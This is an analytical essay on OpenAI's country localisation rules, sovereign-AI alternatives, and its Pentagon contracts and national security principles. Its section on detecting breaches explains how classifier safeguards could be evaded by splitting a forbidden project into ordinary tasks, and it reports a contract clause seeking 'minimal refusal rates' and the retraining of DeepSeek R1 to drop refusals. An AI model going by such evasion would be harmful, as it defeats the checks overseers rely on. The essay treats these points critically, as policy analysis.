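For its closed models, OpenAI offers "localisation". According to *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), it gives the existing model further training. It doesn't train a new model for each country because that would cost too much. Under the rules in OpenAI's February 2026 paper *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, a local version can use the country's language and accents, respect its laws, and reflect its cultural norms and values. In the first pilot, for students in Estonia, OpenAI is adding local curricula and teaching methods.

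The limits on a partner country's control come from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave. The "red-line principles" in it apply to every deployment, including those for governments. They forbid using the models for severe harms such as violence, terrorism, persecution and mass surveillance. They also forbid "targeted or scaled exclusion", manipulation, and uses that undermine human autonomy or discourage people from taking part in civic life. OpenAI commits to protecting users' privacy as well.

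OpenAI makes further promises about products it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Users should have easy access to trustworthy safety information, and localisation must not change "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, it will tell users in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. It will also label anything it adds.

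*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) recounts that GPT-4 described the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between South Korea and Japan. The South Korean government rejects that view, and the answer encouraged Korean efforts to build domestic models. Under the localisation rules, a Korean version of ChatGPT could use the Korean name and explain the government's position in detail, but it couldn't hide that Japan also claims the islands.

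### A demand to suppress political content

Suppose a partner country's law bans criticism of its ruler, and a user there asks ChatGPT what the ruler's critics say. Under the rules, OpenAI could leave out the banned criticism but would have to tell the user it had done so, and it couldn't replace the criticism with invented praise. Albergotti reports that OpenAI plans to handle Emirati law this way, for example by telling a user who asks about gay rights that the request breaks local law.

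Leaving out the criticism changes the balance of the facts, even if every remaining sentence is true. The Model Spec allows this where the law requires it, because it says localisation should never override the stronger rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February paper repeats the rule without this exception, but it promises to label omissions required by law, which assumes that OpenAI will make them. A government can therefore suppress political content in ChatGPT by passing a law against it, as long as it accepts that users will be notified.

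That notice is useful because users who know an answer is incomplete can look elsewhere. Frequent notices would also show how much the state wants to hide, whereas ordinary censorship often leaves no trace. But a government might also require OpenAI to keep its order secret. OpenAI would then have to break the law, break its promise to notify users or withdraw the service, and it hasn't said in its published rules which it would choose.

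Versions built for governments have weaker protections. OpenAI encourages, but doesn't require, API developers and administrators of organisations' accounts to follow the extra consumer rules. In February 2026 OpenAI was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government. Albergotti reports that this version might restrict content and that, according to one person who worked on it, the UAE hoped it would promote a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI planned to keep offering the global version in the country.

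The political line would do limited harm if only officials used the special version, and only to draft letters. But if the government put that version into schools or a public services app, many people would receive official opinion from a tool they associate with ChatGPT. The red line against manipulation would still apply, but OpenAI would decide what counts as manipulation while trying to keep an important customer and source of investment.

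*The Myth of “Democratic AI”*, in the magazine The Preamble, objects that flexible, country-by-country deals leave room for filtering that amounts to state propaganda. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, tells the magazine, "You can't conflate governments and humans." The localisation paper answers part of this objection by setting limits for ChatGPT itself. OpenAI could answer more of it by publishing the restrictions in each government version and regularly reporting how many demands governments make, as Google does for content removal requests.

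### Updates and the power to switch the service off

A host state can stop the service at any time by closing the site or cutting its power, but it can't make the service continue. OpenAI can withhold a new model or retire an old one. When it retires a model, a ministry that has tested its procedures on that model must test them again on the replacement.

Washington's power became much more visible in June 2026, when its restrictions led Anthropic to switch off a leading model worldwide. Nick Reiners argued that this brief shutoff increased Europe's desire for AI sovereignty (Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*). The Norwegian commentator Paul Buvarp wrote that something like a licensing system had emerged in two weeks, and that it might come to determine who may "think with the best machines" (Buvarp (2026), in *Da språkmodellen ble et våpen*). According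 to IPPR, the US government also asked AI companies to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests them for dangers. If even a close ally's safety testers can lose access, a partnership with OpenAI is unlikely to guarantee a country's access.

Contracts could reduce the risk. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. OpenAI made no such promise in the program's launch terms, security paper or localisation paper. A confidential contract might include one, but users would have no way of knowing.

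### Sovereignty as a product

Researchers have begun to ask whether companies that sell "sovereign" AI make their customers more dependent. *Sovereignty-as-a-service* (Grohmann and Costa Barbosa, 2025) argues that the largest cloud companies have changed the meaning of sovereignty from a power that a political community exercised over companies to something that companies offer governments on the companies' terms. The paper examines the websites and announcements of programs that Microsoft, Amazon and Google launched in 2022 and 2023. Amazon defined digital sovereignty as control over "digital assets". Google offered a tool that assessed a customer's needs and recommended Google's own cloud services.

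This method shows how companies describe their products, but it doesn't show what customers gain or lose by buying them. The study also doesn't cover OpenAI. Its argument partly fits the company, whose sovereign offer consists mostly of local storage and a customised service, while OpenAI keeps the model. Altman has also been open about wanting other countries to depend on American technology. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI is wrapping itself in the American flag to sell democratic AI* quotes him telling senators, "we want the whole world on the US stack", from chips to applications.

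Yew and colleagues compare the sale of sovereign AI with the oil concessions that American and British companies held in the Middle East in the 20th century. The companies spoke of partnership and national development, and Aramco, then American-owned, called its business the "Arabian-American Partnership". In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company used complicated formulas to calculate the government's royalties, which turned political disputes over oil into technical ones. Later contracts gave governments more formal ownership, but many still couldn't examine the companies' operations closely enough to exercise that ownership. A government buying sovereign AI therefore needs people who can audit the system as well as a clause that allows an audit.

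The authors acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Oil companies had to go where the oil was, while an AI company can choose among many countries, which probably weakens the host's position. A state that nationalised its oilfields still had oil to sell, whereas one that seized a data centre would get chips that soon become outdated and presumably no usable copy of OpenAI's model. But a country can switch AI suppliers much more easily than it could move an oilfield.

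Meinhardt and colleagues find that sovereignty programs offer real benefits, such as keeping government records in the country and giving local developers their first access to advanced chips, but also deepen dependence on American companies. They warn that partners may have "no viable exit" if OpenAI becomes their only route to the best models. Partners may also provide something other than money. Iceland, for example, gave OpenAI access to high-quality language data in a partnership to preserve Icelandic. The researchers' institute has received money from several of the companies they compare, including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which is a reason for some caution about the comparisons.

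Dependence on a foreign supplier is a weak objection by itself, since most countries already import medicines, aircraft and software. The objection becomes serious when a country can't leave the deal or find another supplier in time. The value of OpenAI's offer therefore depends partly on what alternatives a government has.

### The alternatives

| Option | Rough cost | What the state gains | What it still depends on |
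|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own service | Subscriptions or usage fees | The best models, and sometimes local storage | OpenAI and Washington |
| OpenAI's models on a domestic cloud | Usually higher fees | More legal protection for data | OpenAI for the model |
| A European provider | Fees, often for a weaker model or fewer services | A supplier under European law | Foreign chips, and often foreign models |
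| An open-weight model on its own servers | From a few hundred thousand dollars, plus staff | Control of weights, data and changes | Foreign chips, and the developer for new versions |
| Pooled public compute | Billions, shared among states | A say in who uses the capacity | Foreign chips and the other members |
| A national frontier model | Many billions, repeatedly | Control of almost everything except chips | Foreign chips and scarce experts |

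European providers help most with control over data. The French company OVHcloud won the contract to provide the cloud for the European Central Bank's digital euro, and Germany's STACKIT sells hosting under European law. France's Mistral also offers models, many with open weights. Nearly all of these companies depend on Nvidia chips, so they reduce American control without ending it. Separate infrastructure is also expensive. The Republic of Agora (2025) puts the planned cost of Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud at €7.8 billion.

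Open-weight models give a government the most control for its money. No company can switch off a copy the government already has. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight of the best chips. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars and could meet one ministry's needs. A national service would require many more servers, along with engineers to run them.

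The best open models in 2026 are Chinese, which creates other problems. They often avoid subjects that Beijing censors, and they could contain hidden behaviour. Anyone with the weights can partly correct the censorship, as the American company Perplexity did in 2025 when it retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the original refused. Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out, so a Chinese model is a better choice for translating public documents than for running a power grid. A government that uses one may also lose some goodwill in Washington. American and European open models avoid this problem but are generally less capable.

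Several states could pool public compute in data centres that none could afford alone. In 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for a handful of "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The sum is large for a public research program but less than 4% of what OpenAI has committed to spend on chips and data centres. Among smaller countries, Singapore and Rwanda led work on an AI guide for the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries. Yew and colleagues describe this as an attempt to gain sovereignty through coalitions. Countries that share chips still need a good model to run on them and have to agree on who uses them first.

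A country could also try to train its own frontier model. South Korea has held a competition among five teams to build one, partly to secure its "technological sovereignty". A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) warns that for most countries such an attempt risks becoming "an expensive exercise in futility". A less ambitious national model can still be useful. Singapore's SEA-LION, for example, has outperformed leading companies' models on Indonesian languages, but a small advantage in a few languages may not last as general models improve.

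### Access or autonomy

Most governments were never going to build their own frontier models, and this is the best reply to the criticism that the program makes countries dependent. OpenAI's commitments for chips and data centres are more than ten times Estonia's annual economic output. If Estonia refused foreign models, its schools and hospitals would have worse tools and it still wouldn't have a leading model of its own. OpenAI argues that for most countries the real challenge is adapting the best available AI. Schwartz reports that G42's Kiril Evtimov told the 2025 conference in Malaysia that the arrangement was "probably as sovereign as it will get".

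In *AI and sovereignty* (2026), the economist Tera Allas makes a more general version of this argument. She says the useful question is which uses and parts of the technology justify paying for sovereignty. She cites McKinsey Global Institute research that found other supplier countries exist for three-quarters of the trade that depends on a few suppliers. Countries often have more alternatives than they think, and trying to control everything would waste money they could spend on using AI well.

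This is a persuasive argument against building a national rival to OpenAI, but it doesn't justify relying on OpenAI alone. The best models come from only two countries, and a government that switches from OpenAI to Google or Anthropic is still exposed to decisions made in Washington. Finding a second supplier, the usual remedy, therefore helps less with frontier AI than with most imports. Open-weight models are a partial solution because they are good enough for many public services and cost far less than a frontier laboratory.

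Most partners would probably do best to use OpenAI where better answers are worth the risk of interruption, and to keep an open model ready as a backup for services that must not stop. The backup would cost money even when idle, so a government would have to decide which services justify the expense, probably including tax collection and emergency calls but not lesson planning. Officials could test the backup by switching off OpenAI's service for a day each year.

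## OpenAI's national security work

Partner governments rely on the limits OpenAI sets on its models, and OpenAI has loosened those limits most in its work for the US armed forces. Until January 2024, it banned all military use. It now has an agreement covering the Pentagon's classified networks, and since July 2026 its written policy has not ruled out offensive operations.

| Date | Where OpenAI set the limit | What it barred |
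|---|---|---|
| Until January 2024 | Usage policy | Weapons development and all "military and warfare" use |
| From January 2024 | Usage policy | Harming people, destroying property, and developing or using weapons |
| February 2026, amended in March | Agreement with the Pentagon | Mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions |
| July 2026 | National security principles | Mass domestic surveillance, force or other high-stakes decisions without "appropriate" human judgment, and evading the law or oversight |

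### From a ban to a defence contract

OpenAI's old usage policy forbade activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reports that OpenAI dropped the military example in January 2024 without announcing it. The new policy prohibited users from harming themselves or others, for instance by developing or using weapons. A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted to make its rules clearer and to pursue security projects that suited its mission, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

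Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, objected that the new wording put legality ahead of safety. According to TechRadar, OpenAI employees have revealed that the Pentagon used the company's models through Microsoft even while the ban was in force. Microsoft had a licence to the technology and did not apply the same policies.

In October 2024, OpenAI (2024) linked its national security work to the argument that democracies should lead in AI. It promised to formally review each project against four values: democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability. It gave mild examples of possible work, such as logistics, translation and the study of civilian harm. It also repeated that nobody may use its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons.

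Six weeks later OpenAI formed a partnership with Anduril, an American defence contractor, to train its models on Anduril's data about hostile drones. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024), the aim was to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time". Responding to a drone often means shooting it down, which destroys property. The rule OpenAI had just stated had no exception for self-defence, though most people would accept shooting down a hostile drone as self-defence.

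OpenAI also works with the US national laboratories. It began a bioscience partnership with Los Alamos in 2024, and it says Lawrence Livermore used ChatGPT to build a preliminary fusion model in hours instead of months (OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026)). Both laboratories design nuclear weapons, so civilian and military research are hard to separate there. In June 2025 OpenAI combined this work with its projects for the Air Force's research laboratory, NASA and other agencies in a program called OpenAI for Government, which also offers custom models for national security.

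That month the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million for prototypes "in both warfighting and enterprise domains". The Pentagon paid only $2 million at the start, according to Kundu's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*. The first uses were mostly administrative, and eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Signs $200M Defense Department Deal* quotes OpenAI as saying every use had to follow its usage policies.

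Under its contract, OpenAI acts as an adviser to the Pentagon as well as a supplier, which is a closer relationship than those first uses suggest. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreed to similar terms. The Pentagon could brief the companies on its missions and AI plans, and the companies would advise on its strategy, join simulated crises and forecast the risks of future models. Khlaaf told The Intercept that asking companies to assess the risks of their own products creates a conflict of interest.

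The largest group of military users does ordinary office work. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT for a Pentagon platform with 3 million civilian and military users. This version went live for unclassified work on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026).

### What Anthropic refused and OpenAI accepted

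Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, which only people with security clearance may use. In early 2026 the Pentagon told AI companies that it would contract only with those that accepted "any lawful use". In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to give up two exceptions.

One exception was mass domestic surveillance. US agencies may buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and Amodei argued that AI can now combine these records into a full picture of anyone's life. In his view, this was legal only because the law had not caught up. The other exception was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei accepted that democracies might eventually need them but said current models were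 too unreliable.

On 27 February the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that Amodei said the government had never applied to an American company. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman had publicly backed Anthropic that day, and within hours he announced OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon. The United States began airstrikes on Iran less than a day later, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*.

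OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes part of the contract and names three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI claims that its contract has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. On paper, the two companies' positions compare as follows:

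| Issue | What Anthropic sought | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Broad military use with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance, even if lawful | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, under existing law; tightened in March |
| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons for now | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |
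| Technical limits | Keep its existing safeguards | OpenAI runs its own safeguards, in the cloud only, with cleared staff involved |

The weapons clause sets limits only where the Pentagon's own policy requires human control. The contract cites that policy, Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, which does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires that they be designed so commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that they be tested and reviewed before use.

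OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model, which it supplies only through the cloud and not on "edge" devices such as a drone's onboard computer. An autonomous weapon usually needs its software on board, because an enemy can jam the connection and a delay can make the weapon miss. Cloud-only delivery is therefore a real obstacle to building OpenAI's models into a weapon, but it does much less to stop a model in a data centre from choosing targets that other software then passes to weapons.

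OpenAI also says the contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so the government can't loosen the limits by changing its rules. The published passage gives a full date only for the weapons directive. Lawfare notes that outsiders can't judge how the freeze works without the whole agreement, and objects that limits based on laws outside the contract leave the Pentagon to interpret them. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* concludes that the published language does not appear to meaningfully restrict spying on Americans or autonomous weapons.

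### The March amendment and the reaction

The original contract protected only "private information", which arguably left out anything a data broker sells, the gap Amodei had described. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that after several days of criticism, Altman asked Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, to rework the contract. On 2 March OpenAI announced new language that rules out intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals" and specifically names "commercially acquired" personal information. Altman told staff that the company shouldn't have rushed and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

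The amendment brought OpenAI much closer to what Anthropic had wanted on surveillance, but it covers only what is "intentional" and "deliberate". An agency that collects foreigners' messages in bulk also picks up many from Americans, and the government has long treated this "incidental" collection as lawful. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), a former Pentagon official who had worked on AI called the wording a "get out of jail free card".

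Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, wrote that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to analyse purchased data at scale. But as The Intercept points out, the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data and used it without warrants, and the Pentagon said its lawyers had approved this.

The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, found that OpenAI had an active $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command when OpenAI announced this. Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, formerly led both Cyber Command and the NSA. Cyber Command is a military command, so the contract does not necessarily break the promise, but the promise restricts certain agencies rather than intelligence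 work in general.

Some of the opposition came from inside the company. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics and hardware, resigned on "principle". She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human approval "deserved more deliberation than they got" (The Decoder, 2026). Protesters set up model killer robots in front of the Capitol on 6 March.

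Lawyers focused on the contract's secrecy. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department attorney, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract could settle the matter. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, said he did not believe the contract contained the promise about intelligence agencies. Carson was not neutral, since he co-founded a political group that gets some of its money from Anthropic. Mulligan told one critic online that she had no obligation to share the contract's language.

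### The principles of July 2026

OpenAI published a more general policy, the five-page *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says that David Kris, an outside national security expert, helped run the drafting and that employees took part in listening sessions. The principles also apply to OpenAI's existing work for the Pentagon. At the time, OpenAI was expanding its cyber defence work with allies, including Australia, South Korea and Germany, where it also has OpenAI for Countries agreements.

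OpenAI's case for its national security work starts from the claim that "democratic accountability requires democratic capacity". It argues that governments can't regulate a technology they don't understand, and can't defend people against AI-assisted attacks without AI of their own. The rest of the case applies Altman's argument for a US-led coalition to armies and police forces. OpenAI also warns, as Altman did not in his 2024 op-ed, that powerful AI can weaken the checks on *any* government that has it.

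Because of this warning, OpenAI proposes to choose its partners and limit what they do, rather than follow a simple rule of arming democracies. It gives the United States a special place, mainly because the company is based there and bound by its laws. Other countries need more than an alliance with the United States. OpenAI will also consider how democratic the government is, whether it respects human rights, how strong its oversight and laws are, and how risky the project is.

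OpenAI admits that some important allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". It names no country, but the UAE, with its hereditary rulers, is an obvious candidate. OpenAI says strategic alignment "may matter" in such cases but should not decide the question by itself. This is more honest than calling every partner democratic, and it gives OpenAI a written reason to refuse. But OpenAI doesn't rank the criteria or set a minimum for any of them, so a government with no elections could still qualify if it scored well on the rest. The test also covers only security and law enforcement work, so a ministry that wants a model for permits or schools doesn't have to pass it.

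OpenAI compares its future decisions to common law, in which each case clarifies the rules for the next. Courts publish their judgments so citizens can see whether judges treat similar cases alike, but OpenAI promises to share its precedents "with the company". Without published cases, a foreign government or a voter can't tell whether OpenAI applied the test to the UAE as strictly as it would to anyone else.

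### How much depends on three words

In its principles, OpenAI defines mass domestic surveillance as surveillance by a government of "its own population or other people within its jurisdiction". This is wider in one respect than the added language in the Pentagon contract, which refers to "U.S. persons", a term that normally means citizens, permanent residents and certain American organisations. The principles cover a foreign student in Texas, but the contract's added language probably does not. Neither covers people abroad, so the ban would not stop an American agency from using OpenAI's models to sift the messages of millions of Norwegians or Koreans, whose governments are OpenAI's partners.

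OpenAI opposes "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection and monitoring. That objection does not apply to a program that has official approval and some limits, however many people it covers. The government that wants the program usually also grants the approval. OpenAI does bar some practices regardless of who approves them, including fabricating evidence and punishing people for lawfully exercising their rights.

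The word "appropriate" matters most in decisions about force. OpenAI says a human need not approve every action, but must make an informed decision about the kind of target, the area, the length of the mission and other constraints. An officer might therefore release a group of drones to attack any tank within a marked area for six hours, and the drones would choose which tanks to hit. OpenAI promises "heightened scrutiny" for systems that automate much of the targeting, and says that human judgment must be more than a formality. Many people would still call the drones in this example autonomous weapons. OpenAI describes its red line against directing such weapons as consistent with the principles, but the red line is a term of the Pentagon contract. A foreign army might have only the principles to follow.

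Three invented cases show where the limits lie:

- **Permitted.** Staff officers use a model to plan fuel and ammunition deliveries for an attack abroad, and a commander approves the plan. OpenAI doesn't exclude offensive operations, and the model makes no decision about force. The policy in force before January 2024 would have forbidden this.
- **Barred.** A police system reads social media posts, decides which protesters meet the legal standard for arrest and issues the orders. OpenAI prohibits automated decisions of this kind. It also prohibits retaliation against people who lawfully exercise their rights, but that protection is weaker in a country where protest is illegal.
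- **Unclear.** A US defence agency buys location records from millions of American phones to find a foreign spy's contacts. Analysts need a supervisor's permission to open any American's file. The program is authorised and has a limit, so it may satisfy the principles. The March amendment bars "deliberate" tracking of Americans with purchased data, but the agency could say that it is tracking only the spy.

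Both sides in the unclear case could honestly believe they were keeping the agreement. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing rulings on hypothetical cases like these, without revealing secrets.

### Who could detect a breach

An analyst's request on a classified network goes to a model in the cloud, where OpenAI's safeguards check it. These include classifiers, programs that flag forbidden uses. OpenAI staff with security clearances can also observe some of the work. In February OpenAI said this arrangement would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines.

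That claim is too strong because a classifier has access to the text of a request, but not necessarily to where the data came from or what the agency will do with the answer. A request to match two lists of phone numbers looks much the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or American journalists. Someone can also divide a forbidden project into small, ordinary tasks. OpenAI wrote in July that its visibility in highly sensitive settings "may appropriately be limited".

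The engineers see more of the context, but they have mixed duties. The contract amendment of 27 February lets OpenAI place them in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, to help staff use the system. An engineer who noticed a problem could tell cleared colleagues but would risk prison by giving classified details to a reporter. The amendment's "System Oversight" section might explain who receives warnings, but the government blacked out all of it before releasing the document.

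A model's refusal to carry out a request is a useful safeguard because it works immediately and needs no human observer. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a clause in the released papers called for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the clause comes from a draft, that it rejected the language, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the final version but withdrew the statement hours later. OpenAI's account is plausible, since negotiators often ask for more than they get, but the released papers don't show whether it is true.

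Government overseers could also find a breach. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand records, and congressional committees can question officials in secret, but both need to know what to ask for and depend heavily on what the department has recorded. Courts are less likely to help, because people who don't know that an agency is watching them have no reason to sue. Experience with Anthropic's models is discouraging. The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces used them to identify targets in Iran. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the models had played a part in a strike that killed 120 schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

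OpenAI says it could end the contract if it did discover a breach. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that doing so could seriously harm OpenAI. A federal judge overturned one of the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in August 2026, but an appeals court upheld another in September. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. OpenAI keeps a similar ability and presents it as the main protection in its contract. The government could use the same argument against OpenAI if the two had a dispute.

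### The oversight initiative

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a program for democratic oversight bodies in government. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) argues that small teams working by hand can't check systems that act at machine speed. Over the following year, OpenAI plans to give these bodies $5 million in training, technical support and product credits. It will also test tools that help reviewers study the records behind a decision, including an official's prompts, the model's responses and the other software the model used.

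A reviewer could use such a tool to check, for example, whether an analyst had read the evidence before accepting a model's recommendation. This addresses a weakness in human sign-off, since a signature proves little if nobody can see how the official reached the decision. But the tool can only examine records the agency has kept and agreed to hand over. OpenAI named no institution that had joined, and it can't expand a watchdog's legal powers.

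OpenAI will not see the evidence or the findings, which stay with the participating institutions. This protects secrets and keeps a supplier out of an investigation into its customer, but OpenAI would not necessarily learn through the program that an agency had broken its rules. Reviewers might hesitate to use an OpenAI model to judge another OpenAI model's work, because both could make the same mistakes. OpenAI says the tools will work with other companies' models "where feasible", and reviewers have good reason to insist on this.

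The $5 million budget is small. Two weeks later, OpenAI committed $1 billion, 200 times as much, to subsidised access, training and other support for cyber defenders. Oversight bodies employ far fewer people than cyber defence does, and $5 million could pay for useful trials, but it would not cover much work across the security agencies of several countries.

### Who should decide

OpenAI generally answers its critics by saying that elected institutions should settle the hardest questions about military AI, and that the role of companies "is to help inform those decisions, not make them alone". There is a good democratic reason for this, since nobody elected Altman and a company that could veto military operations would hold a kind of power that the Charter warns against. A Pentagon official made a similar point to Axios during the dispute with Anthropic.

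Amodei also accepts that the department, not a company, makes military decisions. His disagreement with OpenAI is narrower: whether a company should supply its product for every lawful purpose. If one company refuses, the government can buy elsewhere, as it did when it turned to OpenAI, Google and xAI. But if every leading developer refused the same use, they would in effect be setting national policy, and OpenAI's concern would be more serious.

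In practice, OpenAI's approach lets the executive branch decide much of how the Pentagon uses its technology. According to The Intercept, Altman told employees in March that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, would have the final say. Hegseth is an appointed official, and Congress had not passed rules on the disputed uses. A contract for "all lawful purposes" reflects a democratic decision only if legislators have considered the purpose, and they did not write the laws on purchased data with today's models in mind.

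OpenAI supports legislation on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk military uses, but its July statement did not endorse a particular bill. In late November, it was still an open question which uses OpenAI wanted Congress to regulate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

OpenAI is also gaining influence over the officials it hopes to inform. Caroline Zier, who leads its national security strategy, was deputy chief of staff to a defence secretary. In November, two months after Dan Driscoll resigned as Army secretary, OpenAI hired him to advise the United States and its allies on using AI for security. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* that Altman linked the appointment to spreading "democratic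 AI". Former officials bring knowledge that engineers lack, and they also help win contracts. The Brennan Center, an American legal institute, warns that industry leaders increasingly help make policy on buying, testing and overseeing technologies in which they have a financial stake.

A bill on government use of purchased data would be a good test of OpenAI's position. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they oppose using such data for mass surveillance of Americans, and a law would bind every agency and supplier, including those with secret contracts. OpenAI could show that it means to leave the decision to elected institutions by publishing the bill text it would support and lobbying for it as hard as it has lobbied for power lines and copyright exemptions.

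## Whether the strategy fits the Charter

In its national security principles, OpenAI writes that its duty "is to all of humanity", and on the same page it gives the United States a "distinctive role". The Charter states the duty to humanity but doesn't give any country a special role. OpenAI argues that an American lead is the best available way to benefit everyone.

That defence works better for some of the Charter's commitments than for others. OpenAI is free to choose how to pursue the goal of benefiting everyone, but its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival requires a specific action, so OpenAI can't keep that promise by other means.

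### Benefit for all

OpenAI's commitment to use its influence over AGI "for the benefit of all" doesn't require giving everyone an account. A patient in a country without ChatGPT could still benefit from a drug that a model helped to discover. But OpenAI puts access first. In June 2026, *Built for broad benefit*, by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), set the company the goal of giving "everyone on Earth a personal AGI".

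Reaching that goal would take far more computing power than exists today. Partner governments can supply land, electricity and sometimes capital, and the school programs in Estonia and Kazakhstan show that an agreement can bring tools to many people quickly. If OpenAI had waited for an arrangement that every country trusted, fewer people would have those tools now.

However, many of the benefits pass through governments that Washington accepts. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, which together have about 1.7 billion people, a fifth of the world's population. OpenAI is not solely responsible, since Beijing blocks many foreign services and American sanctions rule out most business with Iran and North Korea. But Altman's later proposals would also make access conditional. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*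 (2026) describes his July op-ed in the Financial Times, in which he wrote that "everyone on Earth should benefit from this technology" and proposed a forum that would make it available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules".

These two aims conflict when a government refuses the rules, because its citizens then lose access through a decision they may have had no chance to influence. Neither a nurse in Tehran nor a nurse in Abu Dhabi, for example, can vote her rulers out. Yet the nurse in Abu Dhabi may soon use a model that runs a few miles away, while the nurse in Tehran has no legal access to it. Their access differs because of their governments' relations with Washington, so OpenAI can't justify the difference by saying that it favours democracies.

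People under excluded governments get some benefit from the strategy. They can download OpenAI's open-weight models, and they may benefit from published science and from safer AI elsewhere. A coalition that stayed ahead might also stop their rulers from using AI against other countries. But OpenAI's open models are weaker than its closed ones, and people in China already have strong Chinese models. Chip controls, which OpenAI supported in 2025, restrict China's hospitals and universities as well as its army and police. In his 2024 op-ed, Altman, unlike Amodei, offered authoritarian countries no share of the economic gains.

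OpenAI could answer that selling freely to these governments would be worse for the people they rule. This is probably true of sales to police and intelligence agencies, but it is a much weaker reason to exclude individuals, who could use a model to study or to check a diagnosis. The strategy therefore fits this commitment best if OpenAI treats the exclusion of ordinary people as a harm and tries to reduce it, for instance by regularly releasing open models close to its best ones. If the open models fall further behind, people in those countries will have little reason to think the strategy is for their benefit.

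Even inside the coalition, access depends on the US government. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI agreed in the summer of 2026 to give GPT-5.6 first to partners that the government had approved. A short delay for security tests is compatible with benefit for all, but a lasting policy of serving Americans first and allies second would be much harder to defend.

### Power for one company and one state

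In its Charter, OpenAI promises to avoid enabling "uses" of AI that "unduly concentrate power". This mainly covers what people do with OpenAI's models and doesn't limit how large OpenAI may become. The word "unduly" also allows for some concentration of power, since an elected government needs enough to defend its citizens.

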